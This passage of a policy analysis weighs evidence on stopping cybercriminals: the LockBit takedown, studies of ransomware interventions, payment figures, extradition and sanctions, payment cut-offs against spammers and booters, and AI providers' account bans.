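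LockBit was back online on 24 February. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (2025), Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues checked the group's leak site every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 and recorded 1,856 victims. They found that the police had missed one server, which held the stolen files.

In May 2024, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment that named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as LockBit's leader, according to Security Magazine. An American court can't try him while he stays in Russia, but naming him made it harder for him to credibly promise secrecy to others.

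LockBit's leak site suddenly filled up again on 10 May. Some of the entries were victims it had listed before, so the group may have been trying to look busier than it was. New listings levelled off after police arrested several affiliates in August. They fell sharply after four more arrests on 1 October and were still falling when the monitoring ended.

Victims also seem to have become less afraid. LockBit listed each victim with a countdown to publication, and a listing removed early suggested that the victim had paid. Before the takedown, LockBit removed many listings more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards, nearly all the early removals came in the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues conclude that victims were waiting to see whether LockBit would carry out its threat. However, they could not confirm any payments, and LockBit may have removed some listings for other reasons.

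The takedown also interrupted sales of data. Before it, 83 victims had listings that offered to sell or destroy their data, at an average price of about $905,000. Seventy-seven of these listings never reappeared. The other six came back without a price, which probably means that LockBit published the data for free, so the operation may have left those six victims worse off.

Pa Pa and colleagues also describe LockBit's infrastructure as weaker after the takedown, but their evidence is mixed. The leak site had nine mirror addresses before the operation, 20 in August 2024 and seven at the end of the study. The negotiation portal went from seven addresses to 27.

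LockBit has since returned with a new version of its software. In August 2026 it claimed to have stolen data from US Bank, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026). The bank said it had no indication that anyone had entered its network. In the eight months before the takedown, LockBit had listed an average of about 19 victims a week. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports that it listed 26 and 33 in two consecutive weeks in June, then four to ten a week from early August.

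LockBit is still active, but its share of the market has fallen further. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page listed 18 new entries in 30 days in August 2026. The security company NCC Group counted 749 ransomware incidents worldwide in May, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026). The months and counting methods differ, but these figures suggest that LockBit has a share of around 2 percent in a quiet month, compared with a quarter of the market before the operation.

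Police could use the same tactics against criminal AI services that keep customer accounts. Some sellers of these services already cheat buyers. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied another model. Police who infiltrated such a service could publish proof of the cheating and tell customers that they had found their details.

### Which kinds of intervention stopped groups?

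LockBit is only one case. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) compared 29 interventions against many groups, using leak-site records of 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups up to 4 March 2024. The interventions were of five kinds: arrests, sanctions, freezing cryptocurrency, releasing a decryptor (a tool that unlocks files without payment) and taking down the leak site. The researchers counted a group as stopped if it listed no more victims afterwards and had not reopened under a new name.

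| Intervention | Number | Group had already stopped or rebranded | Stopped afterwards | Rebranded afterwards | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sanctions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Freezing cryptocurrency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Releasing a decryptor | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown alone | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Takedown with arrests, a decryptor or both | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
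| Total | 29 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Twelve of the 29 interventions, including most of the sanctions and arrests, came when the group was already inactive, so their effect could not be tested. For instance, authorities imposed sanctions linked to the Conti group six months to a year after it closed. Of the 17 interventions against active groups, seven were followed by the group stopping.

Takedowns had the best results. Five of the eight that hit an active group were followed by the group's end, compared with two of the nine interventions without a takedown. This surprised many practitioners, as nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed for the study expected leak-site takedowns to be merely symbolic.

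The other methods sometimes helped victims even when the group kept operating. Authorities froze cryptocurrency that the Cl0p group had taken from Maastricht University, and the university made a profit because bitcoin had since risen in value. Cl0p continued after the freeze, and again after police arrested six people in June 2021, apparently from the part of the group that laundered its money. It had listed 66 victims before those arrests and listed 464 afterwards.

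With so few cases, chance could explain the advantage of takedowns. Some of the cases are also doubtful. Ukrainian activists, not police, took down the Trigona group's site, and the DarkSide group may have closed its own. The end of the Egregor group is probably counted twice, as arrests on 10 February 2021 and as a takedown six days later.

A more basic problem is that ransomware groups often close without police intervention. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. They tested whether the share of groups that stopped after an intervention was greater than zero, but it would be more useful to compare that share with the share among similar groups that the police left alone. The study shows that groups often stop after an intervention, but it can't show how many stopped because of it.

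The researchers' own statistical test found no significant change in victim numbers for groups that continued, although they also say these groups typically had fewer victims than before. They compared raw totals over periods of very different lengths, so LockBit's apparent fall from 1,574 victims to 19 is mostly because the data end two weeks after the takedown. Their finding that crime was rarely displaced is also limited, because they could detect a group reopening under a new name but not an affiliate leaving LockBit to work for someone else.

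Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. This may be good advice, since LockBit declined most after repeated arrests, but their study did not compare large and small operations. The study also provides little evidence about any one police force. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* credits Dutch police in its account of Meurs's doctoral research, but the Netherlands took part in only six of these 29 interventions, compared with 20 for the United States.

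### Four ways to judge an operation

Whether a group stopped is a crude measure of an operation's success. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging operations by four things: how badly they hurt the target (severity), how much of the criminal world they affect (scope), how long the damage lasts and how easily criminals can repair it (longevity and reversibility), and what message they send (signalling value). The researchers illustrate the framework with REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit.

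Of the three ransomware groups, Hive suffered the most lasting damage. In January 2023 authorities from 13 countries seized its sites, released decryption keys and made arrests. Its leak site never returned. The FBI also obtained information on 250 affiliates, according to Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware*, and within a day several people associated with Hive had closed their accounts on criminal forums.

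The Hive operation was narrower in scope. Ransom payments reached a record in 2023, the year it took place. Hive's software also survived, according to its operators, who said they had sold it to Hunters International, a group that emerged nine months after the operation.

LockBit easily reversed the damage to its computers and was online again in five days, but the damage to its reputation lasted much longer. Emotet, a botnet that gave many other criminals access to victims' computers, had the widest scope of the four, but it returned about ten months after police took it down in January 2021.

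The effect on REvil is the hardest to judge because authorities acted against it five times. In July 2021, one of its affiliates attacked dozens of firms that manage other companies' computers, and the United States responded forcefully. REvil listed only five more victims after a decryptor became available that September. Its last listing came five days before the takedown in October, so the takedown may have had little left to stop. Some members had apparently joined new groups before the arrests of November 2021 and January 2022. The combined pressure probably helped end REvil, but its end can't be credited to any single operation.

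The framework is useful because it keeps people from mistaking a spectacular seizure for a lasting success. It doesn't establish how much each quality should count. A victim who needs a decryption key this week will care little about how long an operation's effects last, but a government planning its next operation may care mainly about that.

### How much did victims pay?

The most widely used payment figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It adds up the money sent to addresses it has linked to ransomware groups. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives a total of $820 million for 2025, 8 percent less than in 2024.

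The 2025 total will probably rise, because Chainalysis keeps discovering more of the criminals' addresses. Its total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million within a year, and its total for 2022 grew by 24 percent, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. If the 2025 total grows as much as the 2024 total did, it will reach about $900 million and the decline will disappear. Growth of 24 percent would put it above $1 billion.

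Comparing first estimates with each other is therefore fairer. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, provides another check. It counts ransomware incidents and payments that banks and other financial firms reported to FinCEN.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, first estimate | $1.1 billion | $813 million | $820 million |
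| Chainalysis, revised estimate | $1.25 billion | $892 million | – |
| FinCEN, reported payments | $1.1 billion | $734 million | Not published |
| FinCEN, reported incidents | 1,512 | 1,476 | Not published |
| Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) | 72.2% | 63.8% | 28% |

The fall in 2024 looks real, since it appears in both datasets. Payments in FinCEN's data fell by a third, although 2024 was still the third-highest year since its records began in 2013. The fall in 2025 is much less certain, because the first estimates for 2024 and 2025 are almost identical and FinCEN's figures stop at the end of 2024.

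FinCEN's data omit unreported payments and include some attempted payments that may never have gone through. Their median payment for 2024 was about $155,000, twelve times the Chainalysis figure of $12,738, probably because Chainalysis picks up many small payments that never appear in a bank's report. The Chainalysis median jumped to nearly $60,000 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that criminals have started demanding more, because the median is so sensitive to small payments.

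Attack counts are even weaker evidence. The 50 percent rise in 2025 comes from eCrime.ch, which counts the victims that ransomware groups list on leak sites. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied victims from other groups' sites. The groups have a reason to exaggerate, especially after a police operation has made them look weak.

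These weaknesses also affect the share of victims who paid, which Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts at 78.9 percent in 2022 and about 28 percent in 2025. False claims and payments that Chainalysis has not yet found both make this share look smaller than it is. The share has probably fallen a lot, but the reported drop from 64 to 28 percent in one year is doubtful.

### Police, backups and refusals

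The timing of the fall in ransomware payments in 2024 suggests that police operations helped. American authorities disrupted the ALPHV group, also known as BlackCat, in December 2023, and LockBit was disrupted two months later. FinCEN links the fall to these operations. Over the three years FinCEN studied, the two groups took about $648 million, more than a quarter of all reported payments, so weakening them could have reduced the total substantially.

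However, the number of incidents fell by only 2 percent. Nearly all of the decline came from a drop in the average amount per incident, from about $730,000 to $500,000. Two explanations could account for the same totals. Affiliates may have kept attacking but lost the groups that were best at extracting large ransoms, or more victims may have been able to restore their files from backups and had less reason to pay.

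The share of victims who paid was already falling in 2023, before either operation, so the takedowns can't fully explain the decline. Arete credits better backups and software that detects intruders early. Experts quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* say companies have learned that criminals often keep stolen data after promising to delete it, and may attack again if a victim pays.

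By exposing LockBit's broken promises, the police helped teach victims not to trust ransomware groups, so the victims' refusals to pay were partly a result of police work. A better test would compare companies that had similar backups but were attacked by different groups, some disrupted by police and some not. Without that comparison, the most reasonable reading is that the police deserve a good part of the credit for 2024 and less for 2025.

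By 2025 other groups had taken over much of the business. Google Cloud reports that Qilin and Akira replaced LockBit, ALPHV and others, and some analysts counted as many as 85 active extortion groups. New groups can start cheaply. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, and some ransomware code has leaked, so newcomers don't have to write their own. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, thinks attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns", but the extra attacks also mean more victims.

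Ransom payments also leave out most of the cost of an attack. When attackers hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, production stopped in several countries and the damage was estimated at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. That is three times all the ransom payments Chainalysis has traced for the year. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay its attackers in 2023 and still put its losses at more than $100 million. Refusing to pay deprives criminals of income, but a company may still have to shut its factories while it rebuilds its systems.

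## What can be done when suspects live in a state that will not hand them over?

American prosecutors have charged LockBit's alleged leader, but they can't try him while he stays in Russia. When a government won't hand over a suspect, other countries can publish the charges, wait for the suspect to travel, impose sanctions, seize cryptocurrency or put pressure on the government. Arresting suspects when they travel abroad leads most directly to a trial. Seizures can recover very large sums without an arrest. Public charges and sanctions have achieved less on their own.

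How well these methods work depends on why the suspect is out of reach. A government may protect the suspect, as Russia does in some cases, or may have ordered the crime, as North Korea has. Or it may be willing to act but lack the laws, investigators or forensic laboratories. Training and equipment can help the police in this last case, but they are useless when the government ordered the crime.

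### Whom Russia protects

*Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future, argues that Russian authorities protect hackers who are useful to the state, especially to its intelligence services, but act against others when foreign pressure makes them hard to ignore.

The best evidence is the contrast between Cryptex and Conti. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related services, which the US government accuses of laundering more than $1 billion. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case, saying it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million. Russian investigators could hardly have prepared so many arrests in a week, so they had probably known about the business for some time.

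Conti was a ransomware group with close ties to the Trickbot malware gang. In May 2025 German police publicly named four alleged members of the two groups, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom they consider Conti's leader. By October Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. Leaked chats suggest that ties to Russian intelligence are a reason. In one, a malware developer claimed Kovalev had links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In others, a senior member discussed a list he had given to military intelligence and requests from foreign intelligence for information about COVID-19.

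Ransomware groups also behave as if their safety depends on whom they attack. Many forbid attacks on Russia and other former Soviet states, and since May 2024 Recorded Future has also seen bans on attacking China, India, Brazil and other BRICS members.

Russia has still jailed some ransomware suspects. In January 2022 it arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, acting on information from the United States. In October 2024 a military court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in a penal colony, The Record reported. Four more admitted guilt and received five years, but the court released them for time already spent in detention, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. Recorded Future understates the punishment of REvil members by describing it as suspended sentences, since even the released men had spent more than three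 years in custody. Russia also arrested a prominent ransomware suspect known as Wazawaka in November 2024.

Russia's prosecutions of REvil members mostly concerned stolen bank card data. Charges over attacks on foreign companies made no progress after Russia invaded Ukraine and cooperation with the United States broke down. An American court sentenced a Ukrainian REvil affiliate to 13 years in prison for his part in the group's attacks.

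Recorded Future calls its evidence indicators rather than proof. Criminals may boast in private chats about friends in the intelligence services, and some Russian arrests never become public. The theory is also hard to disprove, because anyone Russia arrests can be called expendable and anyone it leaves alone can be called useful. Bribery or rivalry between Russian agencies, both of which the study mentions, could produce the same pattern. There is strong evidence that Russia enforces its laws selectively, but explanations of particular cases are mostly guesswork.

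### When the government is the thief

North Korea steals cryptocurrency to fund its government and, according to American officials, its weapons programme. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korean hackers. They took $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion in the first ten months of 2026, including about $6.3 billion in October from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the Binance money was taken in roughly 20 minutes.

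Asking North Korea to extradite the thieves would be pointless, so other countries have to concentrate on preventing thefts and recovering the money. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen, so better security at a few large exchanges could prevent more harm than arresting a few hackers.

### Weak police forces and scam centres

Many countries struggle to investigate cybercrime even when they want to. Peters and Jordan list shortages of staff, technical expertise and money, and report complaints about police capabilities in countries as different as Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Britain planned to spend £1.3 billion on cybersecurity over five years, compared with more than £2 billion a year on counterterrorism. It then moved more than a third of its national cyber programme's committed funding to counterterrorism and other security work.

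Rich countries can pay for training and laboratories in other countries, and this probably offers the best return where the government is honest and short of money. If the government is dishonest, the help can do harm. Peters and Jordan warn that some leaders who made cybercrime a priority have regularly used the new powers against journalists, dissidents and political opponents.

Weak policing only partly explains why scam centres flourish in South-East Asia, since there have been several large raids. In February 2025, under pressure from China and Thailand, armed groups in Myanmar released about 7,000 people from compounds near the Thai border. Cambodia announced more than 1,000 arrests that July, and in October Myanmar's army said it had found more than 2,000 people at KK Park, one of the best-known compounds. But gangs traffic many of their workers, so a high number of detentions may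 mean the police caught victims and junior staff while the owners stayed free.

On 7 January 2026 Cambodia sent Chen Zhi, founder of the Prince Group, one of the country's largest businesses, to China. The United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on him and the group in October 2025, and American prosecutors had charged him with fraud conspiracy. Chinese state media accuse the group of torturing workers and forcing them to run investment scams. Cambodia sent two other alleged leaders, Li Xiong and Liu Ren, to China in April and June, according to Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026).

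Cambodia detained one of its most powerful businessmen once its government decided to, so a lack of police skills can't fully explain why he had stayed free for so long.

### Public charges and rewards

American prosecutors often publish an indictment, or formal accusation, even when they have little hope of an arrest. In September 2023 they unsealed charges against four alleged members of Conti. Two of them, Maksim Galochkin and Mikhail Tsarev, were still at large when Germany named them again in May 2025. The Justice Department has announced that another Conti member, a Ukrainian named Lytvynenko, pleaded guilty in the United States.

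Public accusations also do limited damage to a criminal's standing. Recorded Future found that several people named during Operation Endgame kept their accounts on criminal forums. One forum user wrote that the risk of decades in prison made legal work more attractive, but others argued that crime still paid better than legal work in poorer countries.

Charges are most useful as preparation for an arrest, because they give police abroad a reason to act if the suspect turns up in their country. The United States sometimes adds a reward, such as the up to $11 million it has offered for information about the Nefilim ransomware case. One alleged member, whom Spain arrested and extradited, has pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department.

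### Waiting for a suspect to travel

Aleksei Volkov, a Russian from St Petersburg, broke into company networks and sold the access to ransomware groups. Police arrested him in Rome, and Italy extradited him. In March 2026 an American court sentenced him to 81 months in prison. He also agreed to pay known victims at least $9.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*.

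Police can arrest suspects who travel abroad, including those accused of hacking for a government. In November 2025 Thai police arrested Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, in Phuket. American investigators say his later employer stole emails from companies and government agencies on Russia's behalf. They traced him partly through a username and phone number he had reused across several accounts. Obrezko has pleaded not guilty and faces up to ten years in prison, according to RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*.

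RFE/RL reports that such arrests have become less common in the past five years, perhaps because suspects have learned to stay at home. Even so, Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand each extradited a Russian to the United States between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). One of the three, Searzhudin Aktulayev, allegedly sent malicious files to about 80,000 users of a freelancing website in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus arrested him in May 2025 and handed him over 15 months later, so his case reached an American court about ten years after the alleged crime.

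Police can also arrest the wrong traveller. In June 2026 Armenia detained a Russian tourist, Aleksandr Ermakov, at the request of the United States, which wanted a man of that name over REvil's attacks. The tourist's lawyers say the two men have different patronymics, or middle names taken from their fathers, and that the American documents left this detail out. According to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026), the Ermakov the United States wants is reportedly already serving a sentence in Russia.

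Even convicted offenders may not serve their full sentences. An American court sentenced Vladislav Klyushin, who had made $93 million trading on stolen company information, to nine years. He went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, along with another convicted Russian hacker, Roman Seleznev. Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars, followed in February 2025. Russia had opened its own case against Vinnik to try to stop his extradition to the United States, and dropped it when he came home. Well-connected offenders therefore have less reason to fear a long sentence. Volkov seems a more typical target, and he has not been exchanged so far.

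### Sanctions

Sanctions freeze a target's assets in the country that imposes them and forbid people there to do business with the target. In July 2025, the United States imposed them on Aeza, a Russian hosting company that served ransomware groups, and Britain followed in September. Recorded Future saw Aeza move some of its infrastructure to companies in Serbia and Britain soon after the American decision. Aeza also continued to take payments through Russian systems that Western sanctions don't control.

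The Russian police had already done more visible damage to Aeza. In April 2025 they arrested two of its leaders for allegedly hosting an online drug market that served Russians. Customers then complained about outages and suspended payments, and rival hosts offered to host them.

Meurs and colleagues compared interventions and found that sanctions on ransomware groups have often come too late. Sanctions probably have more effect on a business like the Prince Group, which had hotels and other property to lose. But the United States also brought criminal charges against Prince and made a huge seizure at the same time, so it's impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

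### Taking back the money

After the Binance theft, companies and officials froze nearly $2.7 billion, about 43 percent of the total. They could do this because some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze coins at a particular address. According to TRM Labs, the hackers still held another $2.4 billion at the end of October in assets that no issuer could freeze.

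Freezing the money is only the first step towards returning it. The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) reports that the American government obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. On 23 November the government announced a court action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). A judge then decides who has a valid claim to the money. Even if Binance recovers everything that has been frozen, it will still have lost more than $3.5 billion to North Korea, unless investigators find more.

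Police can seize a currency that has no issuer, such as bitcoin, if they obtain the private keys that control it. In October 2025, while Chen Zhi was not in US custody, American prosecutors sought to forfeit about $15 billion in bitcoin linked to him, which the US government already held.

Police can also arrest the people who move the money, many of whom live in countries that cooperate. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited Zheng Zhao, a Chinese man accused of laundering money for scam centres in Cambodia. The group he allegedly worked with moved at least $36.9 million through a bank in the Bahamas, converted it into stablecoins and sent it to Cambodia. *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds* (Greig, 2026) reports that eight other people have pleaded guilty. Their convictions did not require Cambodia to hand over a scam-centre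 boss.

### Pressure on the other government

In July 2021 President Joe Biden told Vladimir Putin to crack down on ransomware groups in Russia. Six months later Russia arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil group, and the FSB said it had acted at American request. SecurityWeek's *Four REvil Ransomware Group Members Sentenced to Prison in Russia* also attributes the crackdown to American pressure. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks after the arrests, and the war ended the cooperation. Pressure led to arrests, but how much they helped American victims depended on relations between the two countries.

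China had more lasting success with Cambodia, which handed over three alleged Prince leaders in six months. The United States had also charged Chen, but Cambodia sent him to China. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he faces a charge there that could lead to the death penalty. *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in Liu's case, Chinese police emphasise online gambling platforms that targeted Chinese citizens. Foreign victims of the investment scams may therefore never see a trial that deals with their losses, much like the foreign companies REvil attacked.

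### How many cybercriminals get caught?

The best available estimate is that fewer than 1 percent of cyber incidents in the United States lead to an arrest. It comes from Third Way, the American think tank that published Peters and Jordan's paper. Their other figures vary widely because they measure different things.

| Place and period | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before 2020 | Arrests per cyber incident | Under 1% |
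| England and Wales, 2017–18 | Convictions under the main hacking law, compared with estimated offences | Under 0.005% |
| Six countries, mostly European, 2013 study | Suspects per recorded case of hacking, computer fraud or forgery | About 25% |
| One Eastern European country, 2013 study | Convictions per recorded offence of the same kinds | Under 10% |

The rate for England and Wales compares fewer than 50 convictions with more than 1.2 million estimated offences. It looks especially bad because most victims never report the crime and prosecutors can charge some hackers under fraud law instead. The European rates look much better because they count only crimes that the police recorded. Most of the nearly 70 states that the UN surveyed for the 2013 study couldn't provide enforcement statistics.

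These figures don't measure an offender's chance of being caught, because one person can attack thousands of people. If every offender committed 1,000 crimes and the police eventually arrested them all, there would still be only one arrest per 1,000 crimes. The figures are also old and aren't specific to AI misuse. They do support the conclusion that most cybercrimes go unpunished, including in countries with capable police.

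### The offender's country and the developer's country

A state can obstruct a case of AI misuse by sheltering the offender. If the fraud ring's home, state A, refuses to arrest its members, it prevents a trial. But the AI company in state D can still close the ring's account, and state B can seize the servers if the ring runs a downloaded model there. The victims' country can also charge the members, trace their money and wait for them to travel.

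Existing cases suggest that arrests abroad could work for AI misuse. In November 2026, Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh man whose alleged group demanded $500 million in ransoms (Greig, 2026, *Kazakh ransomware hacking suspect extradited from Italy*). He also faces a charge under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent (Otto, 2026, *Alleged ransomware group member extradited from Italy to face US charges*). The law covers both real and AI-generated images, so prosecutors could also seek to extradite someone who publishes them from abroad.

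The problem is different when the uncooperative state is home to the model's developer rather than the suspect. If a fraudster in France uses an open-weight model from China, French police can arrest him and search his computer without China's help. They would need that help only if he had used a model hosted in China and they wanted the company's records.

Sanctions on the developer would make little sense. Aeza sold a service to criminals and needed their payments, whereas the developer may have broken no law and may not know that the fraudster exists. Sanctions would also hurt lawful users and leave every downloaded copy working. If other governments want safer models in future, they have to persuade the developer's government that it would benefit. Cambodia's handovers to China suggest that such persuasion works best when the government doing the persuading has a lot of influence over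 the other.

When a government itself misuses AI, charges and account closures are weaker still. The Associated Press reported that the FBI blames North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million in 18 months. A hosting company could ban North Korean users, but the state can run open-weight models on its own computers. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still try to stop the money, whichever model the thieves used. AI fraud isn't yet the most expensive part of the problem, since FaceStealer's total was only about 6 percent of what North Korea took from Binance in a single theft.

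AI makes investigations harder for police forces that already lack capacity. Investigators who struggle to copy a phone's data properly will also have to work out which model a scam centre ran, who altered it and what the logs on a seized server mean. Foreign laboratories could do some of this work if the local police preserve the machines instead of simply switching them off.

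## Which companies can cut off an offender, and are AI providers among them?

A fraudster whose government protects him may still need a bank in one country, a domain registrar in another and an AI company in a third. These companies can stop serving him without waiting for an arrest. Cutting off payments has worked best, because offenders find a bank or payment company hard to replace. AI providers can also cut off an account, but an offender can often get another quickly or switch to a downloaded model.

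### Three banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues worked out which companies spammers depended on. They gathered nearly a billion links that appeared in spam between August and October 2010 and visited the websites behind them, concentrating on those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders and, for 76 of them, learned which bank had received the money.

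| What the seller needed | Largest suppliers | Replacing the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month, at thousands of companies |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | At least five days, sometimes weeks, plus set-up fees |

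A seller who lost a domain at the Russian registrar could buy another elsewhere for less than a dollar, so the registrar is a weaker target than its market share suggests. Getting a new merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, takes longer because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all take part in checking the applicant. Some processors also hold back part of a merchant's takings and keep it if problems arise, so a seller who loses an account can lose money he has already earned.

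The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one bank they hadn't seen before, which suggests that few banks wanted this business.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments to the banks that served spammers, but did not test the idea. Brand owners later tried something similar by complaining to the card networks about individual merchant accounts. Many sellers of counterfeit software struggled to find another bank, and some closed. Online pharmacies adapted better. Some disguised their sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics, and others demanded identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out, which also drove away real buyers.

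### PayPal and the booters

In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) tried cutting off payments to booters, the websites that sell DDoS attacks. For about six weeks from April 2014, they recorded which PayPal accounts the booters used. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, along with others it found itself. The study followed 23 booters that had been able to accept PayPal at least half the time beforehand.

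The booters' PayPal accounts lasted about eight days on average before PayPal acted and about three afterwards. The share of the time when customers could not pay by PayPal rose from 20 to 63 percent, and seven of the 23 booters closed.

The study had no comparison group, and it selected booters whose PayPal payments had been working fairly well, so some would probably have done worse anyway. But the share of booters able to accept PayPal fell from 70–80 percent to around 50 percent within a day or two of the first reports, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

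Most of the surviving booters added Bitcoin or another way to pay. Some sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website that hid the booter's name. Others gave out their PayPal details only to customers who wrote to ask for them. Many kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing the money in old ones, which suggests that the alternatives brought in fewer customers.

*Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, uses a leaked database to show how PayPal's action against vDOS affected the booter's income. vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in two years. Its revenue fell from more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in the last full month of data, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). In August 2015, its PayPal income was $12,458 below its recent average, and a $6,360 rise in Bitcoin income offset about half the loss. vDOS then tried other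 card payment processors, but its income from them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June.

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* (2017) that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch when vDOS moved to Bitcoin. vDOS's attacks fell by about 40 percent, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, though the attack data are incomplete.

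Revenue at vDOS stayed low for about a year, until the data end, much longer than the six-week fall in attacks after the police seizures of December 2022. But that fall was measured across the whole trade, and some former vDOS customers may have switched to a rival. Payment interventions can do lasting damage to a criminal business, but there is less evidence that they reduce crime overall.

### Scarce models, cheap accounts

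Few companies offer the most capable hosted models, just as few banks would serve spammers. If all of those companies refused an offender, he would have to use a less capable model. But after a ban he can return to the same company with a new account, and stolen accounts are very cheap. An account, like a domain name, is therefore easier to replace than a bank.

If an account lasts L days before the provider closes it and the offender needs R days to get another, he has access for L/(L + R) of the time. If accounts last 30 days and a new one takes an hour, he has access more than 99 percent of the time. If they last three days and a new one takes five, as a merchant account might, he has access 38 percent of the time. An offender with several accounts open at once will have access more of the time than this.

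A provider can make bans more effective by detecting misuse sooner or by making accounts harder to replace. Banks make accounts harder to replace by checking their customers' identities. AI providers could do the same, but checks would burden lawful users, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous, and would not stop someone with a stolen API key. Checking only customers who send many requests seems a reasonable compromise, since a criminal ring running hundreds of conversations sends more requests than a student does.

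### Millions of bans

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

We can infer very little about the number of offenders from an eightfold jump in six months. One person can open thousands of accounts, and the later totals include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The 2025 report mentioned only violations of the usage policy, so some of the increase may come from broader counting.

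Companies can catch more offenders if they share what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a ring in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further warning signs with other companies and the authorities. In another case, OpenAI used Anthropic's report exposing an influence operation to link that operation to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

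OpenAI has described scam networks probably based in Cambodia in four reports since June 2025. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also covers networks in Myanmar and Nigeria. A network that OpenAI reported in February 2026 posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any of these people had come back after an earlier ban. It would help if AI providers published how long accounts survive before a ban and how often banned users return, since figures of this kind made the PayPal study useful.

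### What governments ask for

Governments asked OpenAI for user data 71 times in the second half of 2024. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, they asked 794 times in the first half of 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
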